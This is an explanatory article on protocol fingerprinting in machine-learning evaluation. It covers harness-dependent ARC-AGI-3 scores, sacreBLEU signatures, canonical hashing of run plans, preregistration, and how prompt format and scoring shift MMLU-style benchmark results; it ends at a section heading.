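# Protocol fingerprinting and the comparability of experimental results in machine learning

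## What are an experimental protocol and a protocol fingerprint?

In machine learning, an experimental protocol is the full set of decisions made to get a reported result from a model: the data, prompts, software, settings, scoring rule and analysis. A protocol fingerprint is a compact record of those decisions, either a short identifier computed from them or a brief list. It lets a reader or a program detect that two protocols differ without reading both in full. Researchers keep fingerprints because a score depends on the protocol as well as the model, and people often repeat published scores without describing the protocols behind them.

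### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Its tasks are small two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's own software around the model and 38.3% with OpenAI's. Both scores came from the same games and the same scoring formula, which compares the model's efficiency with that of human players.

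The difference was in how much of its earlier work the model could access. GPT-5.6 Sol writes out private reasoning before it makes a move. ARC Prize's software discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, a step the company calls compaction.

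Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize wanted a plain setup that treats every company's models alike, while OpenAI wanted the conditions under which its own products run. OpenAI clearly benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since adopted both kinds of test and now publishes the two scores side by side with labels. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a later OpenAI model, scores 62.7% with the "Standard" software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the reasoning. The 62.7% was at Astra's maximum reasoning effort, however, and the 99.9% was one or two levels lower. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter score is 98.6%.

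### Harness, result, pooling, fingerprint

The software that differed in these tests is called the harness, or often the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer between model and task that builds the text given to the model, passes on the model's requests to use tools, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. The harness is only one part of the protocol. OpenAI's post reports two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness, 13.3% and 7.8%, and the 13.3% covers only the public games. Which games to count is a decision about data that inspecting the harness would not reveal.

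A result consists of a number and a description of what it measures. Leaderboards commonly list a model, a benchmark and a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too little, because one benchmark name can cover several collections, subsets and scoring rules. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, to its source. The score is accuracy on the "advanced math" portion of MATH-500, within the collection of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who compares it with another laboratory's MATH score may be comparing results on different problems.

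Pooling means treating results from several runs or studies as measurements of one quantity, and averaging or ranking them together. For example, the comparison that spread after GPT-6 Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the standard harness, a caveat missing from TNW's own launch coverage, which had printed both scores. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still far above 7.8%, so the pooled comparison exaggerated a real gain.

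A fingerprint beside each number would have exposed the mismatch. In *TRIZᵃ*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2026) use a strict fingerprint in a system where a language model rewrites programs that detect network attacks. They list the dataset version, the division into training and test data, the preprocessing, the random seeds, the metrics, the stopping rule and several other fields, then turn the list into a hash, a fixed-length string that in practice changes whenever the list changes. They compare an old program with a new one only when the hashes match, and treat even a small change to any listed field as a new protocol.

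That strictness is useful even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI's post cites two settings to explain its gap, but a note in it mentions that the company also set its limit at 175,000 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text), where ARC Prize had used 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equivalent here because most of the text consists of game grids, whose characters convert to tokens one to one. OpenAI may well be right, but a hash that covered the limit would still differ, and readers could then decide whether the difference matters. A match covers only the recorded fields and does not show whether the protocol was a good one.

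### The layers of a protocol

The decisions fall into layers, and two results can part ways at any of them.

| Layer | What someone has to decide | A difference that a bare score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights, at what numerical precision, from which provider | Two providers serve the same weights with different limits |
| Data | Which tasks, which subset, which examples to leave out | Public games or hidden ones |
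| Prompt | Instructions, worked examples, layout of the question | The same question with or without a worked example |
| Decoding | How the software draws text from the model: randomness, length limit, reasoning effort | "High" effort or "max" |
| Tools and memory | What the model may call on, and what it keeps between steps | Reasoning kept or discarded |
| Scoring | What counts as correct, and what happens to a failed response | A failure counts as zero or drops out of the average |
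| Analysis | How to average, compare and attach uncertainty | Every task weighs the same, or every group of tasks |
| Computing environment | Software versions, hardware, random seeds | Another version of a numerical library |

A model's name is not enough for the top row, because providers can serve the same weights with different limits. In *IB²*, a preprint from the company Iterate.ai, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested a model through several commercial providers, using tasks that could send thirteen images in a single request. One provider rejected requests with more than four images. Another, serving the same weights, advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but stopped at exactly 32,768. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore define what is being tested as a combination of eight elements, including the model, the provider's route, the precision, the request limits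 and the harness, and they do not allow anyone to merge scores from different routes into one row.

The entries at the bottom of the table can be very detailed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a random seed, a temperature of 0.7 (the setting for how much chance enters the model's choice of words), a limit of 2,048 tokens, and the exact versions of Python and the numerical library NumPy. It even reports the interpolation rule for the bootstrap quantiles, which are used to estimate how uncertain a result is.

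### A practice with many names

"Protocol fingerprinting" is a descriptive phrase that seems to have no founding paper or agreed definition in machine learning. Liu and colleagues use it without citing an earlier source. In network security, where the phrase has a different meaning, a protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages, and fingerprinting means identifying which protocol or program produced traffic from the traffic's pattern, sometimes even when it is encrypted. Deri and Nardi (2024) use "Protocol Fingerprinting" as a heading in that sense in *A Deep Dive Into Traffic Fingerprints using Wireshark*. The two meanings could confuse readers of Liu and colleagues' paper, because its test data are network traffic.

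People also fingerprint models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how an outsider can send a set of test questions to a model, store a compact summary of its answers, and check later whether the same model is still responding. This check yields a probability, and it covers only the model's identity, which is one layer of the protocol.

Researchers who fingerprint their protocols usually call the fingerprint something else. Stenstrom and colleagues hash a "run plan", and they add new work to an existing run only if the new work's plan has the identical hash, even when the evaluator thinks the difference doesn't matter. SacreBLEU, a program for scoring machine translation, prints a "signature" of its settings next to the score. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses the terms "protocol hashes" and "protocol-locked repositories".

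Protocols are also commonly called "frozen", which adds a claim about when the rules were fixed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists each protocol file with the date it was frozen and the first characters of its hash, which were recorded before any result existed. This record is meant to address whether anyone changed the rules after seeing the outcome. A fingerprint alone can show only whether two sets of rules are the same. Showing that the rules came before the results also requires a trustworthy date.

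### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

Repeating a run means carrying out the same protocol again, with the same people and equipment, to find out how much the result varies. Reproducing a result means that someone else obtains it from the original data and code. Replicating a finding means testing the same question with new materials, such as fresh data or another model. Stenstrom and colleagues ran each of their systems once and say that they cannot estimate the variation from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analysts' choices affect explanations of a model, has a registered plan for replication on a second model, with fewer random seeds and everything else unchanged.

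A repeat should have the same fingerprint as the original, apart from the seed if the record includes one. A replication deliberately uses new materials, so its fingerprint has to differ, and the difference doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. When two fingerprints differ, a gap between the results may come from the change of protocol, and agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two runs of the same protocol.

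Scientific bodies have used "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability conditions keep the procedure, operators, measuring system and place the same over a short time, while, according to AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, reproducibility conditions involve different places and operators. In 2019, the United States National Academies reserved "reproducibility" for work that uses the same data and code, and "replicability" for studies that gather their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery used these two words the other way round until it swapped them in 2020. In an older computing paper, "reproduced" may therefore have the meaning that "replicated" has in a newer one.

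### A score as a procedure-defined quantity

Metrology also offers a way to describe what sort of quantity a benchmark score is. The standard reference is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* defines a measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure, and notes that measuring may change that quantity, in which case a correction is necessary. For example, a voltmeter draws a little current from a battery and so lowers the voltage being measured. The correction makes sense because the battery has a voltage when nothing is connected, which an engineer who knows the resistances can calculate.

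The procedure used to measure Rockwell hardness is part of what the resulting number means. To find the Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel, a technician presses a specified point into the metal under specified loads and converts the depth of the dent into a number. A different point or load gives a number on a different scale, and the two numbers are not imperfect measurements of one underlying hardness. Every measurement presupposes a procedure and a set of conditions, according to JCGM's *VIM3 2.1 measurement*. But many procedures can measure the same length, whereas a Rockwell number is specific to one procedure, which makes Rockwell hardness a procedure-defined quantity. Engineers can use hardness numbers without difficulty because they agree on the procedure and name the scale.

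A benchmark score, like the hardness number, exists only relative to a measurement procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how the evaluator presents the games, keeps the history and counts the moves, so there is no procedure-independent score to which anyone could correct the 13.3% or the 38.3%. A score three times as high also doesn't show three times the ability. Stenstrom and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about models whose weights a company keeps private. They argue that an outside evaluator can measure only the whole served system, because the evaluator never controls the route, the precision and the limits together.

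Whether the higher score is closer to the model's ability depends on how "ability" is defined. OpenAI reasons that it is closer, attributing much of the model's confusion to the harness, and a player that loses its plans after each move does have a disadvantage that has little to do with its skill at puzzles. But "ability" could mean the best score under any harness, the score under the maker's recommended settings, or the score with tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and execute code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, because the human testers had no such help. Each definition requires its own protocol, and the choice among them depends on what one wants to know.

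### Studies of a model's internals

Research that produces an explanation instead of a score also has a protocol. In a model-interpretability study, researchers inspect a model's internal activity, or alter it and watch how the output changes, and then report an explanation, for instance that a certain group of components carries out a certain task. The protocol includes the prompts, the kind of alteration, the measure of change and the cut-off for including a component. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a shared protocol format for this field. It argues that an instruction to measure whether a feature is "minimal" helps little until people agree what the feature is and how to measure its minimality. *Explanation Multiplicity* goes further and proposes that analysts declare every set of choices a competent colleague could defend, and report what share of those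 sets supports the claim.

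## How is a protocol fingerprint made, and what should it cover?

To make a protocol fingerprint, a researcher lists the fields of the protocol, replaces defaults and imprecise names with exact values, writes the record in a fixed format, hashes it, and saves both the record and the hash with every result. A program can then block comparisons between results whose hashes differ. Hashing takes one line of code. Most of the work is deciding what goes into the record, since hashing a vague record does not make it more informative.

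### From settings to a hash

The layers of a protocol, from model version to computing environment, determine which fields to record, and each field needs an exact value. A model's name can refer to different weights next month, so in *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, Chachamovits (2026) lists each language model he studied by name, with a 40-character code for the exact revision. The record should also include the values of default settings, even though nobody chose them, but sometimes only the provider knows these values. For several hosted models, Stenstrom and colleagues enter "def." for the temperature, meaning that the provider used a default it did not disclose. That is more honest than a guess, but the entry will stay the same if the provider changes the default.

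Some choices that affect results are built into a library's code rather than offered as settings. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small models that predict from a larger model's internal signals whether its answer is correct. They used a standard scikit-learn classifier with early stopping, which keeps the version of the probe with the best accuracy on held-back data. However, they scored their probes by log loss, a measure of how good the predicted probabilities are. They built test data in which the internal signals added no information, then compared two rules for choosing a version of the probe from the same training runs. Choosing the version with the best accuracy gave a false finding in 50 of 120 cases, while choosing the one with the lowest log loss gave none. To change the rule in scikit-learn, they had to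 override one of the library's methods. A record with the entry "early stopping: on" would therefore not identify the rule used unless it also named the library and its version, 1.6.1.

Once the values are exact, the record needs a canonical form, one fixed way of writing it. Settings files often use JSON, a text format that allows pairs of names and values in any order, with any spacing. Two files with the same settings can therefore contain different bytes and produce different hashes. Stenstrom and colleagues sort the names, remove optional spaces and use one fixed character encoding. They then apply SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters.

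Suppose that three files hold the settings for a small test. In the table, HASH-1 and HASH-2 stand in for the real 64-character strings.

| File | As saved | Canonical form | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `{"temperature": 0.7, "task": "demo", "limit": 2048}` | `{"limit":2048,"task":"demo","temperature":0.7}` | HASH-1 |
| B | `{"task": "demo", "limit": 2048, "temperature": 0.7}` | `{"limit":2048,"task":"demo","temperature":0.7}` | HASH-1 |
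| C | `{"temperature": 0.8, "task": "demo", "limit": 2048}` | `{"limit":2048,"task":"demo","temperature":0.8}` | HASH-2 |

Files A and B differ only in the order of their entries, so they have the same canonical form and the same hash, HASH-1. File C has a different temperature, so it gets a different hash, HASH-2. The two hashes would look nothing alike, although only one character of the record changed, so nobody can tell from them how much the records differ.

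Even with the names sorted, one program may write a temperature of one as `1` and another as `1.0`. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a public specification, also fixes how to write numbers. Stenstrom and colleagues name this scheme in their algorithms, but their written definition covers only encoding, order and spacing. A second team working from that definition in another programming language could therefore get a different hash for the same plan. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026), a system for keeping the records of automated research projects, addresses this risk for one of its canonical forms with test cases in both Python and JavaScript.

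A hash also has to be published with the convention used to compute it. Chachamovits publishes hashes of the canonical contents of his records and hashes of the complete files, and warns that the two are not interchangeable. A reader who compares a downloaded file's hash with the wrong list will find a mismatch even though nobody has altered the file.

In the last step, Stenstrom and colleagues' procedure checks whether new work can be added to an existing run. It compares three hashes: the hash of the new work's plan, the hash saved with the run, and a hash freshly computed from the saved plan. The third catches a saved plan that someone edited without updating its hash. If the hashes don't all match, the new work must start a new run. If they do, the program still checks the saved tasks one by one and rejects duplicates and tasks outside the plan.

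### The sacreBLEU signature

Machine translation had a well-known fingerprint years before language models made the problem widespread. The usual score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation. Before counting, software has to split both texts into tokens, for example by separating a comma from the word before it. Splitting the texts differently changes the sequences to be matched, and therefore the score.

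Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect by scoring one translation system's output in twelve language directions under several common treatments. The same German-to-English translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokenizer that users run themselves and 33.0 with the tokenization built into the official scoring script. That 1.8-point gap was the largest, and the average was about 1.0. Post notes that such differences often exceed the gains papers report for new methods. Ignoring capital letters raised the 33.0 to 34.2.

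Other decisions had similar effects. An English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference translation and 25.25 with two. The 2014 English–German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this. When Post replaced rare words in the reference with a single placeholder, a mistake he thought people could easily make, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. An early version of his own workflow had also altered the references, which moved his scores by half a point.

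Readers usually could not correct for any of this. Post tried to work out which treatment each of seven influential papers had used, and for four of them he could not tell. One of the four is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

To fix this, Post wrote sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations and applies its own tokenization, so users don't need to handle the references. With each score it can print a string of abbreviated settings joined by plus signs. Post's example begins `BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1`, which means that scoring was case-sensitive and compared English-to-German translations against one reference. The rest of the string records exponential smoothing (a way to handle sequences with no match), the 2014 test set, the official "13a" tokenization and the program's version, 1.2.10. Users who want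 the longer version of the 2014 test set must request it under a different name.

Researchers still print these strings. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) gives `nrefs:1 case:mixed eff:no tok:13a smooth:exp version:2.5.1` for its BLEU scores. This string doesn't include the language pair or the test set, so a reader has to find both in the paper's text, and two papers on different languages could print the same string.

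*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, treats two sacreBLEU scores with identical signatures as comparable, but adds that papers often omit the signature. Its own experiment suggests that the text must also have been processed the same way before scoring. Running normalization and aggressive tokenization scripts on the translations and references before using sacreBLEU raised the scores by several points. The signature records only the program's settings, not any earlier changes to the text, so Post's decision to keep users from handling the references matters as much as the signature.

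### Readable signatures and opaque hashes

A readable signature lets readers see exactly how two scoring setups differ. If `tok.13a` appears beside one score and another tokenizer beside the next, they can rescore one of the outputs to match. But a signature has to be short enough to print, so it suits a scoring program with a handful of options and would not work for thousands of prompts.

A hash has the same length whether the record contains six settings or every word that the model received. It can also commit a researcher to material that has to stay secret. Stenstrom and colleagues keep their test questions and answers private, but their manifest lists the size and SHA-256 hash of every file, so a later auditor with access to the files could check that they are the originals. However, a mismatch shows only that something differs. Finding the difference requires comparing the underlying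 records, so the hash is nearly useless if nobody saved them. The sensible arrangement is to print a few readable fields and a hash of the full record beside the score, and to keep the record itself where readers can reach it.

General-purpose evaluation software already records much of the information a fingerprint needs. EleutherAI's open-source lm-evaluation-harness saves each task's version number and settings in its results file, along with the random seeds and the Git commit hash, which identifies the version of the harness's code. It can also save hashes of individual questions and prompts. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, logs for each run the task version, the model and its settings, the versions of installed packages and the commit of the evaluator's code. Maintainers decide when to change a version number, so it can stay the same after an edit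 they thought harmless, whereas a hash changes with any edit to the content it covers, even a corrected typo in a comment.

### What one run plan contains

Stenstrom and colleagues' run plan is among the most detailed published examples. For each task, it covers the task's public text, the request as the software rendered it, the configuration of the system under test, the list of source documents, and the harness rules. Hashing the rendered request is a useful precaution because the same task text can reach two models in different wrappers.

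The full plan has 23 fields. Some are ordinary descriptions, such as the benchmark version, the scorer version and the number of tasks. Others are hashes of the task file, the answer file and each request, so the single hash of the plan covers far more text than the plan contains. The software replaces passwords and access keys with the word "redacted" before hashing, which keeps them out of the published record and prevents a new key from changing the fingerprint. The hash excludes the time of creation so that identical plans written at different times still match.

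The plan does, however, include an identifier for the run and a description of the system being tested. It also includes the locations of three files, so using a copy of the same files in a differently named folder would change the hash. These choices suit Stenstrom and colleagues' purpose of stopping anyone from splicing new answers into a finished run. But they make the hash unsuitable for another common purpose, checking whether two models were given the same test under the same rules, because two such runs would have different hashes by design.

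### How fine should the fingerprint be?

Each field added to the record makes accidental mismatches more likely, but leaving one out lets some different protocols match. If the record includes a run identifier, a folder name and the exact time, every run is unique and no two fingerprints match. A record with only the benchmark and model names would have given ARC Prize's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own test the same fingerprint, although the scores were 13.3% and 38.3%.

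No single list of fields suits every comparison, because whether a difference matters depends on the claim. Question order doesn't affect a system that answers each question in a fresh session, but it may change the results of a system with memory. Stenstrom and colleagues' plan has one hash of the task identifiers in sorted order and another of the identifiers in the order they were run. If two runs pose the same questions in a different order, only the sorted hashes match, and a reader can decide whether that is good enough.

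The same idea extends to the whole protocol. A researcher can hash each layer separately, then state which layers have to agree for a given claim:

| Claim | Layers that must agree | Layer that may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another on this test | Data, prompt, decoding, tools, scoring, analysis | Model version |
| A new harness raises a model's score | Model version, data, decoding, scoring, analysis | Prompt construction, tools and memory |
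| A finding survives a change of wording | Every layer except the prompt | Prompt |
| Two sets of answers belong to one run | Every layer, and the identity of the run | None |

Researchers should settle the required layers before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise they can count or ignore a mismatch on a minor field depending on whether they like the result.

Stenstrom and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, through two serving arrangements and got scores of 77.38 and 82.54. Both runs used the same declared version and precision, but three of the eight components that define a system in their protocol differed: the provider's route, the generation of the harness, and the implementation of the tools. Because the components are listed separately, a reader can see that the provider is one of three possible explanations for the 5.16-point gap. A single hash would have shown only that the two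 runs were not the same.

The tool layer in that comparison also shows the danger of defining a layer too narrowly. The tool catalogue, the database tool and its rules for finding fields all had identical hashes, but the parser, the provider's code that turns the model's text into a tool request, was different. Hashing only the evaluator's own tool files would have missed that difference.

Researchers can also combine runs with different fingerprints if they keep the difference visible. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, one model configuration needed a second collection period after the original deadline. The first period contributed 3,049 responses and the second 653. The paper analyses all 3,702 together but gives each period its own fingerprint and shows the split in tables. It treats any difference between the periods as exploratory, since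 the model answered different questions at different times. Stenstrom and colleagues' rule would have forbidden the merger. The looser approach keeps all the responses in the analysis but leaves readers to judge whether the two periods were alike, which they cannot determine from the fingerprints alone.

### Testing whether hashes catch changes

Luo tested how well several kinds of check detect a damaged research record. He ran 20 small experiments on a public dataset of breast cancer cases and put the code, results and history of each into a folder. He then made six copies of every folder, each with one deliberate fault, which gave 120 damaged copies. In the table below, a circular link means that an experiment descends from itself, and a broken link points to a missing experiment. The figures are the number of faulty copies rejected out of 20.

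| Check | Altered code | Altered score | Circular link | Broken link | Missing code | Wrong data type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the fields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Structure of the history | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded hashes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Running the code again | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All four together | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plain Git, or one hash of the whole folder | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

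None of the checks rejected an undamaged folder. Rerunning the code missed the added print statement because it didn't change the score. The recorded hashes missed the faulty links because they covered each experiment's code and score, which a bad link doesn't change.

In the bottom row, Git and a single SHA-256 hash of the folder found everything that XScientist's combined checks found, and Luo acknowledges that his system has no advantage in detection. Its reports are more specific, naming for example the link that forms a circle, while Git only lists a changed file. Luo didn't test whether this helps reviewers.

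In a further comparison, Luo changed the layout of some of the JSON files but not their content. Git and the folder hash flagged these files as changed. A hash of JSON normalized to a canonical form did not, and it still caught all six kinds of fault. The normalized hash is the better choice for settings and results that software may rewrite.

Luo designed the faults and built the checker, so the experiment's perfect scores are weak evidence of how well accidents would be caught in real projects. The comparison was also uneven. Git and the folder hash worked from an untouched copy that Luo had kept elsewhere, whereas XScientist relied on hashes stored inside the folder being checked. Anyone able to alter that folder could also alter those hashes.

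### Hashing the protocol before the results exist

A hash recorded before the results exist can discourage the researcher from changing the method afterwards, as well as inform the reader. Chachamovits tested whether certain patterns in a language model's internal states help predict when it will give a wrong answer under misleading instructions. He fitted his prediction pipeline, hashed it, checked that it reloaded correctly, and only then scored it on sealed data. He also fixed the conditions for success in advance. The patterns had to improve the prediction's AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by at least 0.05, and the 99% interval for the improvement had to exclude zero. A second model also had to show a change in the same direction.

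The improvement was 0.00087, with an interval from −0.0046 to 0.0069. The second model moved in the same direction, but the test as a whole failed. The pipeline was already hashed, so Chachamovits could not quietly swap in another that happened to do better on the sealed data. The threshold was also already set, so he could not present a tiny gain as a success.

In his second study, he departed from the signed protocol. It required him to choose among fifteen versions of the method on one block of data and test the winner once on another, and it recorded that his first study had already opened this data. In September 2026 he applied a different rule to five blocks whose results earlier work had already revealed. None of the fifteen versions passed. He found no document that authorized the change, and he reports the study as a retrospective analysis. Because the signed protocol exists, readers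 can see exactly where the study departed from it.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation* handles changes more openly. Its plan went online as a Git commit before formal data collection began, and it included the hypotheses, the smallest effects worth reporting and the rules for missing data. Two days later, before collection had started for one of the models, an addendum changed the program used to run that model. A second addendum recorded decisions about stopping, one of them made after the fact. Each change has its own entry, so readers can tell what the plan fixed in advance and what came later.

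### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show that the protocol was sound. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, probes selected for accuracy showed a gain from uninformative signals in 308 of 600 evaluations. Each of those evaluations could have had a perfect fingerprint, and a match between them would have shown only that they shared the same flaw.

A fingerprint also does not show that the record is complete. Stenstrom and colleagues list what an outside evaluator cannot observe when a company serves the model: the software that runs it and its version, the template that formats the conversation, the methods for storing intermediate results, and the hardware generation. All of these can affect accuracy even when the weights are the same. A provider may change any of them without changing the evaluator's record, which is one reason runs with equal fingerprints can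 differ.

The record may also be false. As Luo points out, someone who controls the code, the data and the stored hashes can invent a consistent history and compute valid hashes for all of it. An outside party can make later tampering harder by signing a statement about the exact files it examined. But the signature's value depends on the signer's independence, and it doesn't fix a badly designed study.

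Timing needs separate evidence, and even careful researchers may not have enough of it. Stenstrom and colleagues say that they froze their sampling settings before the first request, but their files show only that the settings were in place by 05:50 UTC on 23 July 2026, when the first run began. Chachamovits has records from August with results and completion marks for his second study, yet he reports that he did not run the notebook for that step until 9 September. The notebook would also have filled in values that the August record leaves blank, so he cannot identify it as the record's source. The hashes of these files are valid, but they do not show when the work was done. Dates inside a file or a Git commit come from a computer whose clock its owner can set. To prove that a protocol came first, a researcher has to place its hash with someone else before the work begins, for instance in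 a public registry that adds its own date.

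## How far do benchmark scores move when only the protocol changes?

Changing only the protocol has moved benchmark scores by from a fraction of a point to more than fifty points. The largest shifts tend to occur when a model does not answer in the format the software expects. When capable models are run in different ready-made harnesses, their scores usually differ by five to ten points, which is enough to reorder the leading models because their scores are often that close.

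### Early evidence from multiple-choice tests

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was a standard test of language models for several years. In June 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explained in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* why its leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. Of the three common programs for running the test, the test creators' own code and Stanford's HELM suite each gave LLaMA-65B about 64%, while EleutherAI's harness gave it about 49%.

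The programs differed in how they determined a model's answer. The creators' code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM required the correct letter to be the model's most likely next token out of its whole vocabulary. EleutherAI's harness at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text. Falcon-40B, another open model, scored higher than LLaMA-65B under EleutherAI's method and lower under the other two.

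In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed the separators, spacing and capitalization in prompts without changing the meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B moved by up to 76 points. That was an extreme case, and the model is old and small by current standards. They also found, in a result that may last longer, that the formats that suited one model were a poor guide to the formats that suited another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison neutral.

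### The fragility grid

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured the effect on individual questions. Twelve open, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 questions under 26 configurations, which Parupudi calls a fragility grid. The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. The software always chose the model's most likely next token, so chance played no part in the written answers.

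In 24 of the configurations, the model writes its answer. These combine six orders of the options with four prompt formats: plain letters, letters in parentheses, digits, and letters after an instruction to read carefully. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring. The software shows the model the question without the options, calculates the probability of each option's text as a continuation, and takes the most probable option as the answer. Parupudi's reference configuration uses plain letters, the original order and written answers.

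Google's gemma4-31b, the top model in the reference ranking, scored 88.0% there. Across the grid, its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6%, the widest spread of the twelve models. Even the narrowest spread, for mixtral-8x7b, was 18.5 points. To see which choices lowered scores, Parupudi varied one at a time and counted only the questions that a model got right every time.

| What varies | Configurations | Questions right in all of them, average of 12 models |
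|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference configuration) | 1 | 75% |
| Option order | 6 | 60% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% |
| Everything | 26 | 11% |

Of the three protocol choices, scoring turned the most right answers into wrong ones, even though it had the fewest configurations and therefore the fewest chances to do so. It had the largest effect for nine of the twelve models. Option order, which evaluators often take care to hold constant, had the smallest effect overall.

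The protocol also decided which model won. Four models came first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. The results follow the prompt format closely:

| Format and scoring | Configurations | First place | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six | 87.3–88.6% |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six | 81.5–82.5% |
| Instruction, then letters | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74.2–75.4% |
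| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all six | 60.1–62.8% |
| Likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 60.5–61.0% |

Replacing letters with digits lowers every leading score, but by different amounts. With the options in their original order, qwen3-14b drops from 79.9% to 62.7%, a loss of 17 points. Only qwen3-14b and qwen3-32b score above 60.2% in that configuration, so gemma4-31b must lose at least 28 points. This is a model-by-protocol interaction, meaning that the protocol's effect depends on the model. A simple conversion, such as adding 17 points to every score obtained with digits, therefore would not work.

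### How much comes from likelihood scoring?

A reader who considers likelihood scoring unfair to models tuned for conversation could drop the two configurations that use it, and Parupudi accepts that the effect would then be smaller. Only gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b would come first in any remaining configuration. The other two winners had narrow leads anyway, with llama3.3-70b ahead by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three.

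There is a good case for dropping the likelihood-scored results, or at least describing them differently. Their prompts don't list the answer options, so a question that begins "Which of the following" loses much of its content. The original MMLU code avoided this problem by listing all the options and comparing the probabilities of the four letters, but the grid doesn't include that configuration. Parupudi's "scoring effect" is therefore the joint effect of changing the scoring rule and removing the options from the prompt.

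The effect of scoring is also concentrated in five models, which are largely why scoring ranks as the most harmful choice. For the four Gemma models and qwen3-32b, only 15% to 21% of questions stay correct across the three scoring configurations. For the other seven models, the average is 41%, about the same as the 40% that stay correct when the prompt format changes.

Even so, most of gemma4-31b's range doesn't depend on likelihood scoring. Its best score with written answers was 88.6%. With digit labels and one of the shuffled orders, it scored at most 52.5%, because llama3.3-70b came second with that score, behind qwen3-14b. So at least 36 of the 58 points in gemma4-31b's range remain when the model always writes its answer and only the prompt changes.

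The model scored 88% when the options had letters and barely half when they had digits. This 36-point gap is more likely to have arisen because the software often failed to find an answer than because the model knew less. The software allowed eight tokens of output, searched them for a single permitted letter or digit, and marked the question wrong if there was none. It also converted text to capitals before looking for a letter, so the English word "a" could count as a choice of option A.

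The prompts may also have contributed. Developers tune conversational models on text with special markers around each turn, and a model that receives a bare prompt may start to explain or continue the text instead of naming an option. Parupudi lists the wording of each prompt but doesn't say whether the software added those markers. The published data give, for each question, the number of written-answer configurations in which the software found no answer. Parupudi leaves separating those failures from wrong answers to future work, and until that is done, changes in score across the grid can't be read as changes in knowledge.

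The eight-token limit also prevents models from writing out their reasoning before they answer, as current models commonly do. Parupudi does not claim that effects of this size would appear in large commercial models, which outsiders cannot run under such controlled conditions.

### How demanding is stability under all 26 configurations?

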